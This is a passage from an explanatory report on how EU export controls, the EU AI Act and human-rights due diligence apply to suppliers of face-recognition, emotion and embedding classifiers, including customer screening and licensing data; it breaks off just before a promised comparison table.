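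BAFA equates awareness with direct intent in German criminal law, which excludes careless ignorance and the belief that misuse is merely possible. It adds two situations that count as knowledge or may be treated as such. In the first, the exporter knows of sufficient sources from which it could reasonably learn the facts without special effort. In the second, it deliberately ignores an obvious chance to learn them that anyone else in its position would have taken. The second resembles willful blindness, but the first is closer to reason to know, because it doesn't require the exporter to have avoided learning the facts.

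BAFA also expects a company to combine what its employees know. In its example, developers know that a product is suitable for repression, while sales staff find signs that the customer has used similar products to monitor political opponents unlawfully. BAFA expects that company to notify it. The supplier with the three uninformed colleagues would do about as badly here as under the Boston court's ruling. BAFA warns, though, that investigators and courts may disagree with its leaflet.

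### "Grounds for suspecting"

Article 5(3) lets member states set a lower threshold by requiring a licence whenever an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that cyber-surveillance items are or may be intended for a prohibited use. The exporter must then apply for a licence, rather than notify the authority and wait for it to decide whether one is needed.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists ten of the 27 member states as having such rules: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden and Belgium (Flanders and Wallonia only). The only legal basis in the Belgian entry is a Flemish decree of December 2025, so a Walloon exporter should confirm which regional provision applies. Germany, France (where Idemia is based) and the Netherlands (where Noldus is based) have not adopted the lower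 threshold.

Suppose a supplier has built a face search tool that qualifies as a cyber-surveillance item, and a foreign police force may use it to track peaceful dissidents. The table compares the two thresholds.

| What the supplier did and learned | "Aware" under Article 5(2)? | "Grounds for suspecting"? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer said it would track dissidents | Yes | Yes |
| Careful checks left an 80% chance of misuse | Probably not | Yes |
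| Careful checks left a 20% chance, because of the customer's record | No | Probably |
| Staff left an email about the customer's plans unopened to avoid learning more | Probably | Probably |
| The supplier made no checks, and one web search would have shown the plans | Arguable | Arguable |
| The supplier made no checks, but no reasonable check would have shown the plans | No | No |

A supplier that checks carefully and finds an 80% chance of misuse would have knowledge under the American definition, which includes awareness of a high probability. Under Article 5(2), it can probably sell without notifying anyone, because it lacks positive knowledge. In this respect, the European duty to notify demands less of exporters than the American definition does.

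The awareness standard is hard to apply consistently when a supplier makes no checks. If authorities treat that supplier as aware of whatever a web search would have shown, they judge careless exporters by what they should have found and careful ones by what they knew. If they don't, a supplier can avoid the duty to notify by not looking. BAFA's limit to sources that the exporter knows of and can easily use is a sensible compromise, but it appears in neither the regulation nor the guidelines. The "grounds for suspecting" test works better when a supplier has partial information, because the supplier must apply for authorisation even if it isn't certain. But the test may not cover a supplier that never looks, since a court could find that someone with no information has no grounds for suspicion.

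### Four reviews and their red flags

The Council of the European Union sets out four reviews for each sale.

1. The exporter checks whether the product meets the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, by comparing its technical features with the definition and with the items on the control list.
2. It assesses how someone could misuse the product, alone or as a component. Red flags include marketing that mentions covert surveillance, past misuse of a similar product, and unlawful use of the product against a member state or an EU citizen. Two others are an order for parts that could set up or customise a system known for abuse, and the appearance of the product or a similar one on a list that the EU publishes under Article 5(6).
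3. It looks at the buyer, any resellers, the stated use, the human rights situation in the destination and the risk of diversion to someone else. The red flags are an end user with obvious links to a government with a record of repression or serious violations, one that belongs to armed forces or another group with such a record in a conflict, and one that has previously exported surveillance items to countries where their use led to abuse.
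4. It acts on what it has found. It should stop activities that cause or contribute to human rights harm, draw up a plan to correct them and improve its procedures, and it may notify the authorities.

These red flags suit suppliers of classifiers much better than the American list does. The flag about parts for a system known for abuse describes a component supplier's position almost exactly, and the flag about past exports can apply to an integrator that resells surveillance systems. BAFA adds warning signs about the destination, such as laws that target people for their ethnicity or religion. According to BAFA, a red flag doesn't normally oblige the exporter to abandon the sale, but it should prompt a closer look.

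One weakness of the buyer review is that it relies on end-use statements, in which buyers say how they plan to use the product. Axis relied heavily on what its customers told it, and an abusive police force has every reason to describe its plans as crime prevention. Country reports and the buyer's record can contradict such a statement, but only if the supplier consults them. The fourth review goes beyond Article 5. A supplier that finds an 80% chance of misuse may have no duty to notify the authority, but the sale would be hard to reconcile with the advice to stop contributing to harm.

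### What the authorities license

Notifying the authority doesn't stop a sale, and national authorities refuse few applications. The European Commission reported that in 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, granted 293 and refused 13. Refusals were about 4% of decisions, down from nearly 6% in 2023, when authorities granted 330 licences and refused 20. Exporters may avoid applying for sales they expect an authority to block, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that controls are lax.

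Telephone and other telecommunications interception systems accounted for 233 of the applications, communication monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18, leaving about 23 for everything else. The Commission gives no separate figure for face or emotion recognition, so it's unclear from the totals whether any authority has applied Article 5 to a classifier. In October 2024, SIPRI said the new catch-all had seen limited use so far and suggested that exporters were unsure how to apply it.

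Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states which technologies went where, and seven supplied data. According to the data, Bulgaria approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland approved exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have a record of surveilling journalists and critics. Poland's ministry replied that it had examined the risk of human rights violations and found none in these cases. Human Rights Watch did not show that Azerbaijan or Rwanda had used the exported products for abuse, but its findings cast doubt on how much weight the licensing authorities gave to the buyers' records.

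The Commission publishes types of technology and destinations separately, so readers usually can't match them. It told Human Rights Watch that few companies were exporting such items when it set the reporting method, so more detail could have revealed their identities or breached commercial confidentiality. Human Rights Watch objects that the regulation requires the information and that the data contains no company names. The secrecy also affects component suppliers, who could otherwise use a record of approvals and refusals to judge their own customers.

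According to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), licensing records obtained later show that Bulgaria licensed the surveillance company Circles to export to 15 countries from 2018 to 2023, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The records don't show whether the company delivered anything. Bulgaria's economy minister said that the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses". The Commission replied that member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". Its public response to the earlier report, though, was that it "attaches great importance" to cyber-surveillance items, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026).

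Bulgaria is also one of the ten states with a lower threshold for unlisted items. A lower threshold can bring more sales to an authority's attention, but it doesn't require the authority to refuse them.

### The 2026 evaluation

In June 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole regulation to identify its shortcomings, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The evaluation covers respect for fundamental rights and unnecessary burdens on trade, as the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* explains. The consultation for specialists closed on 11 September. The public consultation closed on 15 October, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use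 Regulation*.

Human Rights Watch wants the EU to require exporters to assess human rights risks thoroughly and publish their findings. It also wants exporters to notify authorities of risks they find with listed items. SIPRI recommends real or fictional case studies, which would help the supplier of a borderline emotion classifier more than another definition would.

None of this would change much for the supplier of a general face-embedding kit unless the EU also changed the words "specially designed". Even a strict duty to investigate buyers would not cover the kit if the duty applied only to cyber-surveillance items. If the EU removed "specially designed", Article 5 could cover a general-purpose component whenever its supplier knew that the buyer planned repression, while sales for phone locks would still need no licence. But suppliers of ordinary face models would then have to check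 their foreign customers too, and governments have so far been reluctant to control surveillance tools with wide civilian uses because they fear disrupting legitimate trade.

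## What the EU AI Act asks of a component supplier

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) may apply even when a supplier has no export to check, as when a German company licenses its face-embedding kit to a Spanish integrator. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses and does not regulate most others. A company's duties depend mainly on its role and the system's stated purpose, and rarely on what the company knew about a customer's plans.

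### Roles and stated purposes

The Act puts most duties on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. This is usually the integrator that builds the finished product. The Act calls the parties it regulates "operators". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists them as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only supplies components is not on this list, but Article 25 refers to it as a "third party".

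But some components are themselves AI systems. Software that labels a face in a video "angry" probably counts as one, so its seller is a provider even if customers always build it into something larger. A file of weights that does nothing until someone writes software to run it is more naturally considered a model, and the Act directly regulates models only if they are general-purpose.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. Providers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and assess whether the system complies with the Act before they sell it.

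The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A supplier therefore gives its face-matching system a high-risk purpose if its brochure offers to find suspects in a crowd, but not if it sells the system for phone locks, even if it privately suspects that one buyer will search crowds with it.

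The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This is an objective test, close to reasonable diligence, because a provider must consider foreseeable misuse even if it didn't expect it. But a component supplier has this duty only if its own product is a high-risk system.

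A provider must also inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty comes from general EU product rules, which apply to all AI systems under the Act, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The rules do not require a provider to monitor its customers, so a provider that hears little about how its system is used will rarely have anything to report.

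### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

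| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
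| High-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 is in the high-risk chapter, so a supplier of a hiring or biometric component has until December 2027 to prepare for it. The Act's bans already apply to every system, regardless of when its provider put it on the market.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

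- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. For example, an integrator might sell another company's crowd-search system under its own brand. The two companies may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An integrator would do this if it took a tool that groups family photos by face and offered it to the police for identifying people in street footage.

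None of the conditions in Article 25(1) depends on what the original supplier knew. An integrator that builds a new system around a bare embedding model already meets the ordinary definition of a provider, so Article 25(1) isn't needed to make it one.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the assessed purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then starts using the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds an analysis of video recordings. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. The retailer's status is less clear if the department only lowers the cut-off for the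 shortlist in the vendor's settings, which could change the system's risks without changing any code.

A police force in the EU that changed the threshold of a face search system, as British police chiefs did, might likewise become its provider. The original provider can remove some of this uncertainty by assessing a range of thresholds in advance. If its assessment covers 0.5 to 0.8, a force that chooses 0.6 remains a deployer, but one that finds a way to set 0.3 may have become the provider.

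### What the original provider hands over

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the specific system and must cooperate closely with the new provider. The Omnibus made this duty more concrete. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the original provider, where relevant, to supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For a face search system, this could mean providing error rates for each ethnic group, a warning that scores fall when faces are partly covered, and a test account. The duty does not override the protection of trade secrets.

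The original provider can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exception makes sense only when a customer changes a system's purpose, because a high-risk system that a customer rebrands or modifies is already high-risk. The maker of the family-photo tool could put one such sentence in its terms and owe the police integrator nothing. The integrator would still have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems, but without the maker's help.

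The exception gives suppliers a reason to state limits on use, but the Act does not require them to check whether customers respect those limits. Schnurr notes that the Act also leaves unclear where suppliers must state the limits and whether they must support them with technical safeguards. A customer also appears to have no duty to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. The maker of the photo tool could therefore stop being the legal provider of a police system without learning that the system existed.

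### The written agreement

Article 25(4) is the provision that most directly concerns component suppliers. It applies to anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process that is part of a high-risk system. The Omnibus added the words "AI model", so the provision clearly covers a classifier or embedding model supplied as weights alone.

The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must specify, in a written agreement, the necessary "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The measure is what the provider needs in order to comply fully with the Act, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act does not list documents or deadlines. Schnurr suggests what suppliers may have to share for particular obligations:

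- for risk management, the component's intended purpose, the risks the supplier has identified, its measures against them and the scope of its tests;
- for data quality, the type of training data, known gaps and the results of any bias assessments;
- for accuracy and security, how performance varies between settings, what makes it deteriorate, and known vulnerabilities;
- after the sale, updates, relevant logs and serious incidents, including incidents in other systems that use the same component.

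In Schnurr's view, the duty covers a customer's request only if it relates to a specific obligation under the Act, and a supplier should have to share more if its component has more influence on the system's risks. For example, an emotion classifier that produces half of a candidate's score would justify more questions than a component that only crops the picture. The supplier could send sensitive details to a trusted third party for checking.

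Under the agreement, information flows mostly from the supplier to the integrator. Article 25(4) does not oblige the integrator to tell the supplier who its customers are or what they do with the system, although the supplier can ask for this in the contract. The duty therefore helps the integrator understand the component much more than it helps the supplier see downstream misuse.

Article 25(4) is also hard to apply to long supply chains. Suppose one company trains a face model, another turns it into an emotion kit and a third builds the kit into a high-risk system. The article mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system, so on a literal reading the third company needs one with each of the other two. But it and the company that trained the face model may not know of each other. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts instead, and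 limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system.

He also thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use, as they can under Article 25(2), although Article 25(4) contains no such exception. To prevent abuse, he would not let a supplier with a direct contract rely on a statement ruling out high-risk use if its conduct or the circumstances showed that it "was aware of, and had accepted" that use. This would make the supplier's knowledge relevant under Article 25(4), which does not currently mention it.

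The proposal has a gap. A supplier that sells through a reseller has no direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system, so it would owe nothing under Article 25(4), even if it knew exactly how the provider was using its component. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series of papers, though CERRE states that the views are Schnurr's own. His practical objection is still strong, because a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify.

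Official guidance on this point might resolve some of these questions, but none seems to have appeared. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to recommend voluntary model contract terms. In late November 2026, the Commission's page on Article 25 did not link to any guidelines or model terms.

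### If a supplier refuses

The Act has no procedure for forcing a supplier to sign the written agreement required by Article 25(4). As adopted in 2024, its article on penalties sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties of providers, importers, distributors, deployers and some others. The supplier's duty under Article 25(4) is not on that list. The article leaves other penalties to member states, but only for infringements by "operators", a term that does not cover a company that only supplies components.

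If a supplier refuses to provide information about its component, the provider of the high-risk system bears most of the consequences. The provider may be unable to complete its documentation or show that the system is accurate enough, and then it cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU. It can test the component itself, find another supplier or give up the product. The supplier mainly risks losing the customer, which matters little to a company with many others. Schnurr fears that suppliers may withdraw components from high-risk uses altogether if they find the duty uncertain or excessive.

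### The exemption for open-source components

Article 25(4) does not apply to suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. "Components" must include other AI models, even though the exemption doesn't mention them, because otherwise there would have been no need to exclude general-purpose ones. A developer who posts a face-embedding model for anyone to use, change and share therefore needs no agreement with the integrators who build it into police systems.

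A separate exemption, in Article 2(12), covers whole AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It does not apply to high-risk or banned systems, so an emotion detector for offices is unlawful even if it is open-source.

A developer who uses a model's licence to prevent misuse could lose the Act's exemption for free and open-source components. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe a free and open-source licence as one that lets people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. A licence that forbids surveillance restricts who may run the model, so it might not qualify. The developer could then owe a written agreement to every provider of a high-risk system that uses the model, which a developer who set no limits would not owe. The recitals also say that components offered for a price should not benefit from the exemption, so a company that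 sells a commercial licence for the same weights may lose it for those sales.

### Why most classifiers are not general-purpose models

The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to apply this definition. They are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

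The guidelines give an indicative two-part test for whether a model is general-purpose. Its training must have used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes both parts may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that only transcribes speech.

A typical face-embedding model fails both parts. Suppose the network performs 25 billion operations per image and its developer trains it with 20 passes over six million images. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as normal use, because the software must also calculate how to adjust the weights. The total is 25 × 10⁹ × 3 × 6 × 10⁶ × 20 = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/11,000 of the threshold. The model also generates no text, images or video. An emotion classifier would normally fail for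 the same reasons.

Text embedding models are a closer case, because developers make some of them from large language models. Training a language model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion words or parts of words takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold. This uses the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each word or part of a word. But a model converted to produce only embeddings no longer generates language. The conversion also takes little computation, and the guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The supplier of the embedding model is therefore probably outside these rules, but it can't be certain, because the test is only indicative and a text embedding can serve search, sorting and many other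 tasks.

A supplier whose model is not general-purpose must still make the written agreement required by Article 25(4), unless the open-source exemption applies. If the supplier sells the model as part of a complete system, the Act's bans also apply, as do the high-risk rules if the system's purpose is on the high-risk list.

### Banned uses and foreseeable misuse

Article 5 of the AI Act bans several uses of classifiers and embeddings, including inferring emotions in workplaces and education, and sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions. A retailer in the EU could not lawfully use a detector for one ethnic minority on its customers. The ban on sorting has an exception for categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement", which a supplier to the police could try to rely on.

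These two bans cover selling the systems, putting them into service "for this specific purpose" and using them. On the natural reading, a supplier infringes the bans if it offers a system for the banned purpose, but not merely because a customer decides on its own to use a system that way.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices go further, stating that providers should not put a system on the market if someone is reasonably likely to use it directly in a banned way. Providers should build in effective safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude banned uses in their terms and give deployers suitable instructions. These expectations apply regardless of what the provider actually foresaw, so a complacent manager who never thought of the workplace would also fall short.

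The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Omnibus shows what a binding version could look like. Under its new ban on generating intimate images without consent, a provider may not sell a system intended to produce such images. It also may not sell a system that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" achievable without significant technical modification. The EU wrote this test only for the new bans on generated material, so a supplier of an emotion or ethnicity classifier can argue that lawmakers knew how to prohibit foreseeable misuse and chose not to in its case.

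### Systems sold outside the EU

The Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market or into service there, wherever the providers are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people use a system's output in the EU. A Dutch supplier that sells an ethnicity classifier only to a police force in Asia fits none of these descriptions, so the Act's bans do not cover the sale. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the Act to EU companies that supply banned systems abroad, but the final text does not include this.

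Such a supplier has to check the export regulation instead, which covers only products on its control list, including those specially designed for covert surveillance. A company could therefore sell foreign employers an emotion classifier that it could not lawfully sell to European ones. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even inside the EU.

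### An emotion classifier in hiring software

Suppose a French company sells an emotion classifier for market research. Advertisers show commercials to paid volunteers, and the software scores their faces for amusement, boredom and other reactions. An integrator buys the classifier and builds it into hiring software that scores candidates in video interviews. An employer in Spain then rejects a candidate whose face the software labeled anxious.

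The integrator would become the provider of a high-risk system if its change of purpose made the system high-risk. But if the French company sold a complete system, that system was probably high-risk already, because emotion recognition from faces is on the Act's high-risk list whatever the sector. A provider can classify a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and doesn't profile people, but scoring individual volunteers is probably profiling. The exemption for systems that serve only scientific research is unlikely to help, because market research is a commercial activity. From December 2027 the French company would have to assess the system's conformity, including the risks of foreseeable misuse.

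The hiring software is banned, because the broad interpretation of "workplace" in the guidelines on prohibited practices includes candidates during recruitment. No conformity assessment or written agreement can make the product lawful, and both the integrator that sells it and the employer that uses it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The French company has no reason to hand over documentation, since the duty to do so exists to help a new provider comply with the high-risk rules.

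The result changes if the integrator builds something else with the same classifier.

| What the integrator builds | Status under the Act | What the French company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising test that scores volunteers' faces | Probably high-risk | A written agreement |
| Hiring software that scores candidates' emotions | Banned | Under the guidelines, terms that exclude this use and feasible safeguards |
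| Hiring software that ranks written answers and uses the classifier's face detector only to check that a candidate is on camera | Probably high-risk | A written agreement, probably a short one |
| Cockpit system that detects fear in pilots to prevent accidents | High-risk, if it meets the ban's exception for safety | A written agreement |
| Hiring software with emotion scores, sold and used only outside the EU | Outside the Act | Nothing under the Act |

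The third product could raise the question of how much a component must contribute to a decision. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification deal with systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. Consultation on the draft closed in July.

The entries in the table don't depend on what the French company believes about the integrator. The software is banned and the guidelines call for the same safeguards whether the company's manager put the chance of emotion scoring in hiring at 5% or 95%. The misuse was reasonably foreseeable in either case, because companies were selling face analysis for job interviews years before the Act.

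What the French company knew would matter if a regulator accused it of breaking the ban. If it had adapted the classifier for interviews or promoted it to recruiters, its documents would show that it supplied the system for the banned purpose. If it had only known of the integrator's plan and sold the standard version, it could defend itself using the wording of the ban, though the guidelines would count heavily against it. Regulators must also consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. The rejected candidate would receive none of the fine, and a claim for compensation would depend on other law, such as the EU's product liability rules.

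## Screening customers, writing terms and acting on warnings

Export rules often let a supplier sell a face-embedding kit to a police force that plans ethnic profiling, and the EU AI Act doesn't require the supplier to investigate its customers. The most detailed advice on such sales comes from voluntary standards. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, companies should avoid harming human rights and address harm connected with their business.

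In September 2020 the US State Department published guidance on applying these principles to products with surveillance capabilities, whether or not the supplier intended those capabilities. According to Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), the guidance covers biometric identification and data analytics sold to foreign governments and to private buyers with close ties to those governments, and is particularly helpful for sales that need no export licence. It does not cover sales to American police. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) has no such limit, and applies to companies that provide models, code or open-source components as well as those that build and use finished systems.

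### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

The Guiding Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm. A supplier causes harm if it runs an abusive face search itself. It contributes to harm if its own conduct substantially helps or encourages someone else to run one. It is directly linked to harm if a customer misuses its product but the supplier's own conduct did not contribute.

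In an OECD example, a company sells worker-monitoring software that flags fatigue and frequent negative statements about the employer. One buyer, which had reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting, uses it to decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. The supplier contributes to this harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked safeguards and the buyer's record made harm more likely. Another customer, a university, says it wants the software for a productivity study but uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The supplier does not contribute to that harm, because neither the stated use nor the customer suggested a high risk.

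This test depends on what was foreseeable. The OECD's reasoning would be the same if nobody at the supplier had read about the buyer's fine, so it is closer to a test of reasonable diligence than of actual knowledge.

A supplier that contributes to harm should stop contributing, help to remedy the harm and press the customer to change. A supplier that is only linked to it should press the customer to prevent further harm and provide a remedy, but need not provide one itself. A link to harm can become a contribution over time. In another OECD example, a company buys training data from a firm that mistreats its workers, and the company may come to contribute to the harm if it keeps buying and does nothing. The same reasoning would apply to a supplier that keeps renewing an abusive police force's licence.

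### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes parts of these standards compulsory, but only for very large companies. The European Commission says amendments to the directive entered into force on 18 March 2026. The amended text (European Union, 2026) covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. The research group SOMO counts 2,907 companies above the new thresholds, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) explains that member states must pass national laws by 26 July 2028 and apply most of them a year later.

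The directive probably does not cover most misuse, even by these companies' customers. It applies to a company's "chain of activities", and the downstream part of that chain in the 2024 text includes only the distribution, transport and storage of products for the company or on its behalf, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The chain therefore includes a reseller that distributes the face-embedding kit for its supplier, but not a police force that uses the kit. The 2026 amendments do not appear to have changed this.

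The limit was controversial. Sustainable Investor's *EU Council Narrows Scope of Supply Chain Due Diligence* reports that EU governments had proposed a version that left out harm from the use of products. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, campaigners replied that many of the technology sector's most severe human rights risks arise downstream, and that companies had too little incentive to follow voluntary standards.

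*EU CSDDD Finalized*, by the sustainable business consultancy BSR, reads the directive somewhat more broadly. It includes harm linked to a company's own products, such as discriminatory AI systems, but acknowledges that the directive's coverage of customers' misuse is unclear. On this reading, a very large supplier would have to address bias in its own emotion classifier and might also have to consider who buys it.

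### Rating the component

A supplier can rate a component's potential for misuse before anyone buys it. According to Ropes & Gray, the State Department recommends asking whether a product can collect sensitive data about identifiable people or derive sensitive insights about them, whether it can do so without modification, and whether it is a critical component of a product that does. The face-embedding kit is a critical component of any crowd search built on it. An embedding model that sorts equipment manuals meets none of these criteria.

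The State Department also considers whether other suppliers offer much the same product. Refusing a sale achieves less if the buyer can easily buy from another supplier. But every supplier in a crowded market could make that argument, so it should count for little when the likely harm is grave.

The OECD suggests a short questionnaire for all new systems and a deeper assessment of those that show signs of high risk. It measures severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone. A questionnaire is quick and consistent, but the engineers who complete it may consider only the uses they intended. Outside experts and people from affected groups are more likely to think of other uses, though consulting them takes longer. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, regrets that the guidance does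 not identify the many risks from AI. Suppliers therefore have to identify many of those risks themselves.

Suppliers are most likely to go wrong by rating only a component's intended use and ignoring its other possible uses, as Noldus arguably did when it described FaceReader as a research tool. A supplier should suspect this mistake if it has rated all its products low-risk, or if police forces keep ordering a product whose assessment doesn't mention police.

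A high rating may justify changing the product. The State Department suggests removing some capabilities before sale, as Noldus did with ethnicity recognition. The supplier of the face-embedding kit could sell phone makers a version that returns only "match" or "no match" instead of the face vectors. An integrator would then find it much harder to train an ethnicity classifier. The integrator could still build a crowd search by comparing a face with thousands of photographs one at a time, so the supplier would also need to limit the number of stored faces.

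### Screening buyers and resellers

The quickest check is to compare the buyer's name with government lists of restricted parties, but an abusive police unit may not be on any of them. Searching news and human rights reports turns up more, and official lists of red flags can guide the search. The State Department advises suppliers to examine the particular agency that will use the product, including its ties to the security services and any record of targeting journalists or minorities. They should also look at the country's surveillance laws and whether courts or other independent bodies enforce them. Embassies and local human rights groups may know of unpublished abuses, but consulting them takes time and may reveal a confidential deal.

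One standard source for screening customers, the State Department's annual country reports on human rights, has become less reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refers exporters to these reports. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says the department had generally added topics over the years but "streamlined" the reports on 2024. The Intercept's *Trump Orders State Department to Overlook International Human Rights Abuses* (2025) reports that officials had instructions to stop criticising governments for restrictions on free elections or serious harassment of human rights organisations. A supplier that reads only the latest report could approve a buyer it would have questioned after reading an older one. It can reduce this risk by also reading earlier editions and reports from independent groups.

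A supplier that sells through resellers may never deal with the final customer. It can investigate each one itself, which is slow, or rely on resellers to do so. The OECD recommends training resellers, writing diligence requirements into their contracts and giving them a way to report risks. Resellers often know the local market better than the supplier, but they lose money when they turn a customer away. The supplier should investigate if a reseller never reports a doubtful customer, or if support requests arrive from organisations the reseller never named.

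### Asking about end use

A form on which the buyer promises to use the product lawfully takes a minute to complete and is of little use for finding misuse. Specific questions are harder to answer falsely. The supplier of the face-embedding kit could ask:

- whether the system will compare a face with one stored image or search a gallery, and how large the gallery will be;
- where the photographs will come from;
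- whether the system will process live video;
- who the final customers are, and whether they will hand the work to contractors;
- who will check a match before anyone acts on it.

The supplier can then compare the answers with the order. A company that makes phone locks, for example, does not need to search ten million faces.

An integrator may refuse to name its customers because it fears losing them to the supplier. It could disclose only the type of customer and the country, or give the names to a trusted third party, but the supplier would then have to rely on someone else's judgement. Sales staff can undermine screening questions by telling buyers which answers will get approval. Identical answers from unrelated customers are a sign of this. The OECD suggests making responsible conduct part of sales teams' performance incentives, since staff who earn commission on every sale have a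 reason not to find problems.

### What a second check adds

Most of the doubts that these steps raise will have innocent explanations, because few customers intend misuse. Suppose a supplier has 2,000 customers, of whom 10 intend misuse. Its first screen catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,990:

innocent customers flagged = 0.05 × 1,990 = 99.5

share of flags that are true cases = 8 / (8 + 99.5) = 7.4%

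The screen flags about 108 customers, but only about eight of them, or 1 in 13, are true cases. If the supplier refused everyone flagged, it would turn away about 100 legitimate customers.

Now suppose a specialist investigates each flagged customer by questioning its managers, reading public tenders and contacting local experts. The specialist confirms 7 of the 8 true cases and clears 90% of the innocent customers, leaving about 10 of them under suspicion. The supplier now has 17 serious cases, of which 7 (41%) are true. If the first screen takes 15 minutes per customer and the second check takes ten hours, the total is 2,000 × 0.25 + 107.5 × 10 = 1,575 hours, or roughly one employee's working year.

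The supplier could catch more cases by spending more time. The table compares four programmes, with the numbers of customers rounded.

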